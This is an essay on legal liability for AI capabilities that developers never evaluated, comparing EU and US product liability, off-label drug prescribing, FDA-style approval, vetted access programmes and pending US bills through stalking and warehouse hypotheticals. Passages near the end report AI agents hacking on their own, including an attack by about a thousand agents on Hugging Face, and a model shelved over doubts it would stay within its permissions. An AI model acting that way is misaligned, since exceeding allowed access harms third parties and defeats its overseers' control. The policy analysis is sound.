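Suppose that nobody could have discovered the new model's photo-location ability before 1 March, users post about it on 2 March, and the man uses it in June. By then the ability is public knowledge and OpenAI still controls the model, so OpenAI can lose the defence. Its lawyers might argue that the word "or" lets OpenAI choose the earlier date, but under that reading the mention of control would have little point. A developer that keeps control therefore has a strong reason to watch what users find and act quickly.

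The directive may also reward a developer for giving little thought to what others might do with its model. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes liable as its manufacturer. If product safety rules set no threshold for what is substantial, Article 4(18) requires that the change alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and that it create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk.

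Suppose the start-up downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to locate photographs. If the developer's assessment described that change, the first condition is not met, and the start-up does not become the manufacturer of the modified model by this route. If the assessment left it out, the start-up may well become the manufacturer. A developer that assessed its model carefully could therefore have fewer other companies to share the compensation with than one that barely assessed it.

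This reward is limited, because the developer remains liable for defects that were already in its model, and a court judges foreseeable use for itself, regardless of the risk assessment. The start-up is in any case the manufacturer of its own program, and the model is a component of that program. The supplier of a defective component can also be liable, but it has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the finished product. OpenAI could use that defence if most of the danger came from the start-up's map-matching program. Both companies would therefore have reason to test the model with and without the program.

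The dating site would probably pay only if it could not name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the woman's request. But if it sold the program under its own name, it would count as a manufacturer.

### Hosted and open-weight models

In both the United States and the EU, the developer of a hosted model takes on more responsibility after users discover a capability. A US jury could find the developer careless for continuing to offer a dangerous ability after learning about it. In the EU, the developer can lose the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The developer also has usage records, which can help a victim prove which model was involved.

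With an open-weight model, the woman may not even be able to prove which model the man used, because he ran it on his own computer. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier form of release. Under negligence, they at least have to weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release itself unreasonable. The jury should also count the benefits of releasing weights, such as independent safety research.

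American product liability might not apply if the developer gave the weights away with no commercial motive, because it covers only commercial sale or distribution. Negligence law would still apply. The European directive similarly excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services is probably still covered, since the directive applies to commercial supply even when the product is free. If a hobbyist releases the model and the start-up sells a program built on it, the woman can claim against the start-up, but the start-up cannot use the directive to recover anything from the hobbyist.

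European law does not make clear when a commercial developer loses control of open weights. The developer cannot change copies on other people's computers, so it could argue that its control ended at release. Knowledge that emerged two years later would then not count against it. But under Article 4(5) of the directive, control requires only the ability to supply updates, not to install them, and a developer can always publish a safer version. If courts accept the developer's argument, the directive will give companies a reason to release weights and give up control of them, which would work against victims of later discoveries.

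### What contracts can and cannot shift

Terms of use are a contract between a company and its user. The woman never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so they cannot take away her claims. The terms may still help OpenAI argue that it had told the man not to track people, but a clause forbidding this is also evidence that the company foresaw that users might do it.

Terms of use may protect a developer more against claims by the user who accepted them. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI has cited its limitation of liability and Adam's alleged misuse in *Raine*. If such terms defeated claims over deaths, developers could escape much of the responsibility for testing by forbidding whatever they had not tested. In the EU, Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive prevents this by barring manufacturers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability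 to an injured person under the directive.

Companies have much more freedom to divide the cost among themselves, for example through an indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover another's losses. OpenAI could require the start-up to repay any damages that result from the start-up's program. The start-up could ask OpenAI for the same promise, though it would have little bargaining power. Under the directive, a victim can recover the full amount from either of two companies liable for the same damage, and the company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree in advance not to recover anything from a small company that supplied defective software.

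If the victim's damages come to €2 million and the start-up has promised to cover OpenAI's losses, the start-up should end up paying the whole amount. But if it has only €100,000, OpenAI has to pay the other €1.9 million, because its agreement with the start-up does not bind the victim. If OpenAI is not liable to her, perhaps because the start-up's own design caused the defect, the start-up's promise does not help her and she may never recover the €1.9 million.

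## Where the comparison with off-label prescribing holds and fails

When an off-label prescription injures someone, the patient usually knows which doctor chose the drug, and the doctor had a label listing the uses the regulator had approved. In the hypothetical photo-location case, nobody with professional duties decided to use the model to find the woman, and the model had no list of approved uses. Medicine's way of dividing responsibility therefore only partly fits AI, and it fits some users and capabilities much better than others.

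### What drugs and models have in common

Drug makers and AI developers both test a product for a limited number of purposes and then sell it to people who find other uses for it. Practising clinicians discover many new uses for drugs, and outsiders showed that GPT-3 reasoned better when it worked step by step and that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played good chess. A rule confining people to tested uses would have blocked valuable uses in both fields, and it would probably have led to more deaths from childhood cancer.

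After release, the maker of a drug or an AI model usually has more money and data than anyone else, but little reason to test a use that is already popular. Trazodone's makers sell the drug for insomnia without running a trial of that use. OpenAI had paying customers who used o3 to work out where photographs were taken, and a careful test might have brought it bad publicity and pressure to add safeguards.

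Companies may not do the further testing they formally commit to. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies, or 31%. Yet a drug maker has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because its profits depend on getting its next drug approved. US law doesn't require AI developers to get approval for their next model, so a regulator would have less leverage over them.

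AI developers have a weaker excuse than drug companies for skipping tests because of cost. A drug trial costs millions of dollars, while Goedecke spent $15 testing whether models could work out where a photo was taken. But his test didn't measure how often people use that ability to stalk someone, which could be as hard to find out as how often an off-label drug hurts patients. A doctor may see the patient again, whereas the developer sees a request and never hears from the person being stalked. It is reasonable to expect developers to run cheap tests like Goedecke's before release, but evidence of harm will probably come slowly in both fields.

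### The label

A drug label includes information from experiments that the regulator required. The regulator must also accept the label's wording before the company can sell the drug.

AI developers publish two kinds of document that do part of what a drug label does. System cards report tests, largely of dangers and general skills, and usage policies list what customers may not do. A drug label names a few supported uses and doctors judge the rest, whereas anyone with an account can decide whether to try a use that the policy doesn't forbid. The developer writes both documents itself, and in the United States it doesn't need a regulator to approve them before release.

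It is misleading to call working out where a photo was taken an off-label use of o3, because "off-label" implies somebody had approved other uses. The term fits better when a hospital translates discharge instructions with a model that has a published translation score, because the hospital can see what the developer tested.

It is also hard to say what an AI label should describe. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training or a new scaffold can change an AI system's risks, which makes it unclear when a regulator is dealing with a new product. It is also unclear whether an injury involving one system is evidence about another. A label for the model alone could be out of date once somebody builds a better scaffold, and labelling every scaffold would mean testing thousands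 of them.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, wants developers, at minimum, to document their base models clearly, including the training data, so that others can evaluate the products built on them. Such documentation could also help testers find capabilities that haven't been evaluated. If OpenAI had disclosed before releasing gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that it trained its models on chess games, testers would have had an obvious reason to try chess.

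### Promotion

Approval before sale also gives the FDA control over how a company markets a drug to doctors and the public. AI developers face no such limit, and they sell their models as useful for almost everything. The web page for Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* has a menu offering Claude for healthcare, financial services, government, legal work and school teaching, among other things.

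After users found that GPT-6 Astra could control robots, OpenAI advertised the results. A drug maker that promoted a newly discovered use could face a misbranding charge. But copying the drug rule would make little sense for general-purpose models, because they have no list of approved uses and the rule would therefore forbid either nothing or nearly all advertising.

Simon's theory of off-label inducement would transfer more easily, because liability depends on whether the company encouraged a careless use, not on whether a regulator had approved it. Under this rule, a developer might be liable if it urged hospitals to translate drug doses with a model tested only on newspaper articles. The rule would do little for the woman in the photographs. OpenAI demonstrated photo location to intelligence professionals, much as a drug representative might address specialists, which is very different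 from encouraging anyone to track down a former girlfriend.

### The prescriber

American drug law can leave off-label use largely to doctors because they know their patients and can be sued for carelessness. Carpenter and Ezell observe that professional standards and injury law regulate the use of drugs after approval, and that similar institutions for AI are still in their early stages.

Of the organizations that deploy AI models, a hospital most closely resembles the prescribing doctor. Its staff owe patients reasonable care whether or not they use AI, so a developer's warning would reach people who have the duty and the ability to act on it. A law firm has similar duties to its clients. The learned intermediary rule could work fairly well for such deployers. The developer would explain what it had tested, and the hospital or firm would decide whether that was enough for its intended use.

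But deployers may be poor testers. Carpenter and Ezell warn that they may have less expertise and money than developers, and may lack confidential information about the model. The trial in which GPT-4 barely helped doctors suggests that professional training doesn't guarantee skill with AI.

Most people who use a chatbot are not acting as professionals, and they use the model without an intermediary. *Safe before sale* (Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) examines which lessons from the FDA could apply to overseeing general-purpose models. It argues that an assessment should consider where people will use a system, how competent the intended users are, and whether people can choose not to interact with it.

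A doctor can explain a risk to a patient and ask whether she accepts it, but the woman in the photographs gets no such choice, because the man looking for her has every reason to keep her from knowing. This is where the comparison fails most seriously. Medicine can tolerate a lot of experimentation partly because the patient who takes the risk may also benefit. When someone uses a model to work out where a photo was taken, the user benefits and a stranger bears the risk, so the user's willingness to experiment doesn't justify it.

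The comparison fits somewhat better when the user is the one harmed, as in the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death. But he was 16 and had no doctor deciding whether the product suited him, so he was more like someone taking an over-the-counter medicine.

### Spreading a use and stopping it

Off-label uses usually spread as doctors copy one another, which can take years. They can also spread quickly, as hydroxychloroquine did in spring 2020, but each patient generally still needs a doctor's prescription. Using o3 to work out where photographs were taken became popular in about a day, and anyone with access could do it. Carpenter and Ezell also expect some AI risks to spread easily across borders, so a national regulator would depend more on other countries' rules than the FDA does.

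The developer of a hosted model can also stop a use much faster than a drug maker can. A drug company can recall its product, but it can't remove the doses people already have at home. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and in June 2026 it shut the model off for all of them.

An AI developer can sometimes remove one use and leave most of the others, as Anthropic tried to do with its new filter for Fable 5, whereas a drug company can't make a trazodone pill that treats depression but not insomnia.

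A developer that hosts its own model can watch for dangerous uses after release and block them, which a drug maker cannot do. Post-release legal duties no stricter than a drug maker's would not account for this ability. The drawback is that monitoring requires inspecting customers' requests.

With an open-weight model, the comparison fails in the opposite direction. When a company withdraws a drug, people eventually use up or throw away the remaining pills, but copies of a model don't run out, and anyone who has one can make more.

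### Prescription-only models

Project Glasswing is the nearest thing AI has had to a prescription-only drug. In April 2026, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations, but not the general public, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could repair important software. On 2 June it announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements first (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). According to *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the model's documentation, partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but did not block them.

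Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader Cyber Verification Program in October. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but approved users face fewer restrictions. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes three tiers.

| Tier | Who can get access | What they may do |
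|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software, and researchers who have reported flaws before | Respond to attacks and analyse malicious software |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also try to break into systems with the owner's permission |
| Specialized | A small group of organisations that Anthropic vets together with the US government | Test safety-critical systems such as power grids and flight systems, with the fewest restrictions |

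LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) reports that users accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. By the end of November, verified security teams in the US public sector could also use the newest version, Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026)). A similar programme vets life-science organisations, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

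These programmes resemble prescribing in that access depends on the user's expertise and purpose. But a drug company doesn't decide who gets a medical licence, whereas Anthropic chooses most of its approved users itself. It also sells to them, so it has a commercial reason to approve applicants generously. Competitors may also worry about the consequences of applying. The government takes part in vetting for the Specialized tier. It also controlled access for a few days in June, when it let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 before lifting the export controls (The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026)).

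Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. Claims Journal reports that more than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

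But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. In June, Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck, and in October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The number of flaws found is only a stand-in for what matters, the number of attacks that succeed. Flecainide also improved a stand-in measure, suppressing extra heartbeats, but it raised the death rate. Nothing suggests that Glasswing has backfired in that way.

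Restricted access also works only while other suppliers don't sell equivalent products without restrictions. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools to defend themselves. Vetting 200 organisations was manageable, but vetting hundreds of thousands would be closer to running a national licensing system.

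A company also can't use a vetted-access programme to guard against a danger it doesn't know about, such as an ability it hasn't looked for. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview because it had discovered the model's hacking ability before release.

### The debate over an FDA for AI

Some people want to go further and require a government agency to approve AI models before release. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for this on a podcast in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He argued that drug companies have to persuade the FDA before they can sell a new drug, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). OpenAI had just shelved a new model after testing raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions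 and stay within its permissions. Developers can already block their own releases, as OpenAI did, but Hinton wants a regulator to decide. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* makes the related argument that companies have already broken voluntary commitments.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse permission based on the results. They argue that it works for drugs under conditions that AI doesn't yet meet. Drug regulators know many of the common dangers, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure them in large groups of patients. AI testers have to think of a danger before they can look for it. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that US regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

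Enforcement would also be difficult. A regulator might detect the training of a very large model from the computing power it takes, but people can modify existing models with far less, and some will do so abroad. The regulator might also need to act before release, because someone could steal an unreleased model and run it, whereas a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf.

The AI Now Institute suggests applying the FDA's approach to finished products with a particular purpose, because it is more practical to check whether those are safe and effective. Identifying every possible harm from a base model in advance, it warns, may be intractable. This approach would suit the hospital's translation system. It wouldn't catch the stalker's use, because the start-up would submit its program as a tool for verifying dating profiles, not for finding former girlfriends.

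Drug approval has the same limitation. The FDA had already approved flecainide and tiagabine when doctors prescribed them in ways that hurt people. An FDA for AI would still need a way to handle uses that emerge after approval, and in medicine doctors and the courts do much of that work.

Even so, approval could produce information that nobody now has a reason to produce. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) considers this one of the FDA's main lessons, because the agency's requirements helped build a field of knowledge about drugs. The institute also complains that AI policy has concentrated on risk and paid too little attention to whether systems work. This matters for the hospital because a translation system can hurt patients just by working poorly.

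Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI in the future. Drug regulation itself took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but review before sale came only in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until after 1962. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, but it also recommends that regulators first take or seriously pursue seven preparatory steps. Neither proposal would let governments wait indefinitely, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that trial and error is a bad way to deal with an irreversible catastrophe.

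By the summer of 2026, much of the American debate had shifted from comparing AI with drugs to comparing it with finance. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers under government supervision. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the industry and the administration could soon agree on something similar. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also preferred independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control.

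An industry body could probably update its tests faster than a government agency, but the companies it tested might have too much influence over it. Financial oversight is also more intensive than the comparison may suggest. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or thousands of figures from each bank every quarter.

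The US government had already approved a model even though no law set up an approval process. When it lifted the export controls on Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A drug company knows what kind of evidence the FDA will want before it applies, whereas Anthropic learned that it needed approval three days after releasing the model.

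## Proposals for dividing responsibility, compared on one example

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several rules that go beyond the comparison with drugs. The rules differ mainly in whether the developer, the harness builder or the user should pay when a capability nobody measured causes damage. These differences are easiest to see when each rule is applied to the same accident.

Suppose a developer sells access to a hosted model. The developer has tested whether the model can break into websites, but not whether it can take over industrial machinery. A small firm builds a harness that lets the model control industrial equipment by giving it a library of equipment manuals and a way to send commands to machines. The firm sells the harness to factories that want to test their own security. One customer mistypes a network address, and the model switches off the refrigeration in a stranger's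 warehouse, ruining $10 million worth of frozen fish.

The customer was careless but can pay only $100,000. The harness firm never checked that its customers owned the addresses they entered, and it has $2 million. Unless the developer pays as well, the warehouse's owner will get back at most $2.1 million. LawAI, a legal research group, warned senators that existing liability law might "penalize the wrong actors" and leave victims without compensation, and this owner could easily be one of them.

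### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures, published in July 2026 by a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. It would make the largest developers strictly liable for catastrophes that their models cause. A catastrophe means any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
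- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months

The bill covers a developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run and controls a model capable of causing such a catastrophe. The developer would be liable however careful it had been, and could not argue in its defense that the model had behaved unexpectedly. People harmed by a capability that had not been evaluated would therefore not have to prove that anyone should have tested for it.

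The ARCH Act would not help the warehouse's owner, because the $10 million loss is below the bill's $1 billion threshold for property damage. But the bill adds up property damage over a year. If the same thing happened to 101 warehouses in 12 months, the total would pass the threshold, and the developer would presumably owe all of the owners.

The bill exempts anyone who uses a frontier developer's model but isn't a frontier developer, including companies that "wrap" or "orchestrate" the model. The harness firm would be exempt, although it could still be liable under other laws. The bill would also void any contract requiring the firm to cover the developer's losses under the Act. The Future of Life Institute defends this by arguing that developers use contracts to push liability onto businesses with limited ability to test or safeguard the models.

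That argument is weak for the warehouse accident, because only the harness firm could have tested the model and harness together before selling the product. The exemption removes one of the firm's reasons to run that test. In the experiment by Riegler and colleagues, too, almost all of the capability came from the harness. A supporter could reply that the firm could still be sued for negligence, and that the developer, facing enormous liability, would stop selling access to firms that did not test. This reply is reasonable for a hosted model but does not work for open weights, which a harness builder can download without the developer's agreement.

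The ARCH Act has a separate rule for open weights, which makes a developer that releases them strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes that occur within five years. For hosted models, the bill sets no such time limit and doesn't require the catastrophe to be foreseeable. A developer could therefore owe billions for an unforeseeable catastrophe if it hosted the model, but nothing if it released the weights. A lawyer might argue that the general rule also covers open-weight models, but then the separate rule would have little purpose.

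The five-year limit also works poorly for capabilities that users discover late. Someone could build a much better harness for a model in its sixth year, when the developer could no longer be liable under the Act. But the limit gives developers a date after which they can stop setting aside money for an old release.

### Treating the model as a product

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a companion bill for smaller harms. It would settle whether AI is a product by declaring frontier models to be products and their developers to be the manufacturers. It would cover any model that can work across several kinds of mental task and could cause a death or serious injury if people lost control of it. The bill sets no minimum loss, so the warehouse's owner could use it.

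The developer would stop being the manufacturer only if it proved that someone else had "substantially altered" the model and that the alteration had caused the harm. The alteration must also have changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at its last update. Prompting and routine fine-tuning (a modest amount of further training) would never count as substantial alterations, and neither would any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible.

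It is less clear whether a harness can count. The harness firm did not change the model's parameters, and the developer sells access so that other companies can build software around the model, so the developer would probably remain the manufacturer. Under the EU's directive, the answer to a similar question can depend on what the manufacturer wrote in its initial risk assessment. Under the companion bill, the answer depends instead on what the developer could reasonably have foreseen, so a developer would gain nothing by writing an incomplete assessment.

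The warehouse's owner would still have to show that the model was defective. The court would have to consider whether the developer tested for dangerous capabilities, tested again when the way people used the model changed, and monitored the model after release. The developer would have to keep its test results and incident reports for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could assume they would have hurt its case. This would partly offset the developer's incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities, because missing records could be as damaging as bad ones.

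If the model was defective, the owner could collect the full $10 million from any company whose conduct was a proximate cause of the loss, including the harness firm or the customer. The company that paid could then recover a share from the others. In its one-page summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says each company's share depends on its actual contribution to the harm.

A developer could object that this makes it the insurer for every badly built harness. If the court assigned 70% of the responsibility to the harness firm, the developer would still have to pay at least $5 million of the firm's $7 million share, because the firm has only $2 million. The reply is that someone has to bear that loss, and the developer earned money from the model while the warehouse's owner had nothing to do with it. The developer could also raise its prices or require harness firms to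 carry insurance. It could not require them to cover its liability under the Act, because the bill would void such contracts.

A similar bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, is already before the US Congress. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in autumn 2025. It would make a developer strictly liable if its product was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Customers often make typing errors, so pointing a security tool at the wrong network is a foreseeable misuse. The phrase concerns how people use the product, so a developer might be liable even if it did not foresee the capability that made the misuse dangerous.

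The bill also allows claims for careless design, and its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product, which is unusually close to the definition of an unevaluated capability. But the owner would normally have to prove that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. The developer could reply that removing the model's understanding of industrial equipment would have made the model useless to engineers. The owner could suggest a filter that blocks commands to machines until the user proves ownership.

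A deployer that substantially modifies a product, or intentionally misuses it, becomes liable as a developer. A use the developer intended does not count as either. If the developer has not specified an intended use, a court infers one from the target market and how the developer distributes the product. A company that advertises its model for almost everything would therefore find it hard to blame a deployer for an unusual use.

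The harness firm might be a developer anyway, since it designed its own AI system. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would also cover purely financial losses, which victims often cannot recover under negligence law. It would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier.

The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supports the bill because it puts responsibility on the companies that make AI products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it would set back American AI and the economy. Bexis (2025), writing on the Drug & Device Law Blog, objects that the bill's findings treat chatbots' responsibility for teenagers' deaths as established when no court had yet ruled on it. That criticism is fair but has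 little bearing on the bill's rules, because each plaintiff would still have to prove that the product caused her harm.

### Making those in control do the testing

Another proposal, on who should test, comes from Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), who studied supply chains in which several companies contribute parts of an automated system. As Riegler and colleagues summarise their work, each company sees little beyond the companies it deals with directly. Cobbe and her co-authors call this limit an "accountability horizon". They would therefore assign responsibility according to who controls the system, regardless of the contract terms.

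In the warehouse case, the developer sees the harness firm as one account among many. The firm knows what its program can do and could check the addresses customers enter, but it cannot inspect the model's training. The customer knows which factory it meant to test. None of the three knows enough to prevent every accident, but the firm could most easily have prevented this one.

Riegler and colleagues apply the same principle when they ask harness builders to assess their own harnesses and developers to publish results as lower bounds. The developer's report might state that the model broke into 30% of a set of websites in a basic harness, and that nobody had tested it on industrial equipment. The firm would then know that it could not rely on the developer's tests for that use.

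One objection is that criminals who build harnesses will ignore the duty. Riegler and colleagues accept this, but they intend the duty for people who publish or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators, companies that build on models, and buyers who test products before purchase. For criminals, they would rely on restricting access to dangerous models. This answers the objection for a firm that sells its harness openly, though a company that uses its harness only in-house would be harder to find.

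Some defenders of access restrictions argue that building a good harness takes expertise, so withholding the best models still stops most attackers. Riegler and colleagues reply that published harnesses are easy to use, and that states and organised criminals already have the expertise.

Riegler and colleagues deliberately do not propose who should pay, which is the bigger gap for the warehouse's owner. A court might treat the firm's failure to test as negligence, but the firm would still have only $2 million.

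### A rule modelled on drugs

A rule modelled on off-label prescribing would let anyone use a released model for untested purposes, without requiring a list of approved uses. The developer could promote a use only after publishing a test of it, and would have to warn people once it knew a use was risky. After XDOF's tests, for example, OpenAI could have advertised that its model controlled robots, as long as it also gave the failure rate.

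On these facts, the developer would owe the warehouse's owner nothing, because it had not promoted the model for industrial equipment and did not know about the ability. The harness firm and the customer would pay if they had been careless. But the developer would share the liability for the fish if a different customer had told it two months earlier that the harness could control machinery and it had done nothing.

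The main objection is that the first victim bears most of the loss. Defenders could reply that the rule protects the freedom to experiment, which has produced many valuable uses of both drugs and models, and that a quick warning would protect others. This reply is more convincing for step-by-step prompting than for machinery. The rule also gives the developer a reason not to learn what its customers are doing, so it would need to cover what the developer should have known as well as what it knew.

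The RISE Act, a bill before the US Senate, is similar to part of this approach. If a professional such as a doctor or lawyer used an AI product to serve a client, and the developer met the bill's conditions, the client could not sue the developer under state law over an error. Exceptions would include fraud and knowing misrepresentation. This resembles the learned intermediary rule, but it would not affect the warehouse case because no professional was advising a client.

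### Insurance and rewards for reporting

Compulsory insurance could address the harness firm's lack of money. If the law required the firm to carry $10 million of liability cover, the warehouse's owner could collect the full amount once she proved the firm negligent. Before setting a price, the insurer would also have a reason to ask whether the firm had tested its harness.

Insurers normally base their prices on past claims, and there are none for a capability that nobody has discovered. They might charge too little and be unable to pay claims, or charge so much that only large companies could afford to build harnesses. Supporters could answer that insurers already cover new risks by capping the payout and adjusting the price each year. A capped policy would protect the warehouse's owner, but it would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe.

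Bounties might prevent some accidents by paying people to report what they find. According to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*, OpenAI offers researchers up to $50,000 for reusable attacks on its safeguards. A user who discovered that the model could control refrigeration equipment might not qualify, because there may have been no safeguard to defeat. A bounty for unevaluated capabilities would have to pay users for discovering them, even when no safeguard was defeated.

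A bounty is unlikely to attract criminals, who may be able to earn more by using a discovery than by reporting it. It is more useful for motivating ordinary customers, who now have little reason to write a careful report. The developer would also need a way to decide what counts as new, or it would receive thousands of reports about abilities it already knew about.

People who report discoveries may also need legal protection, since some companies' terms of service restrict testing. A law could bar a developer from suing such people or closing their accounts if they test in good faith, report privately and give the developer a fixed time to correct the problem. Someone caught misusing a model might claim to have been doing research, so the law could exclude anyone who had not reported before being caught, or who had tested on other people's systems without permission. An early report might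 have prevented the loss of the fish, but neither bounties nor legal protection would compensate the warehouse's owner.

### Bills in Congress in late 2026

In autumn 2026 the debate in Washington was mostly about AI agents that hack on their own. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) describes a hearing on 30 September at which senators discussed an attack by roughly a thousand agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts without instructions. Gabriel Weil argued that no one might be legally liable when an agent does something a person would be prosecuted for (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

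Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough. She also quotes the researcher Ben Hayum, who considers it "unsettled" whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

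Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October (Targeted News Service). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc writes that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under such a rule, the warehouse's owner would not have to argue over whether anyone should have tested the model on machinery. It might matter whether "developer" meant the company that trained the model or the firm that turned it into an agent.

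Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act around the same time. The bill, described in 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, would amend the hacking law. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that would recklessly cause damage.

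Under the "should have known" wording, a developer could not escape liability for an unevaluated capability just by not testing for it. In the warehouse case, the developer knew that its model could break into websites, so a jury could well decide that it should have expected other kinds of hacking. The customer would probably not be liable as an operator for its typing error.

Reports differ on whether the senators had introduced this bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it. Hawley also faced resistance in his own party. At the hearing, other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

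Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested at the hearing that Congress let victims of hacking by agents sue developers and deployers. According to LaCasse, Ohm would reserve strict liability for deaths and serious injuries. The warehouse's owner would get the right to sue, but she would have to prove fault because she lost only property.

The remaining bills are mostly about catastrophes. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating one that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. No text was public as of 14 September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Another discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent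 foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). That duty could help the warehouse's owner. On the day Trahan released her draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

The bill that Anthropic was circulating in October defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*). California's SB 53 uses similar figures. The loss of the fish would fall far below either threshold.

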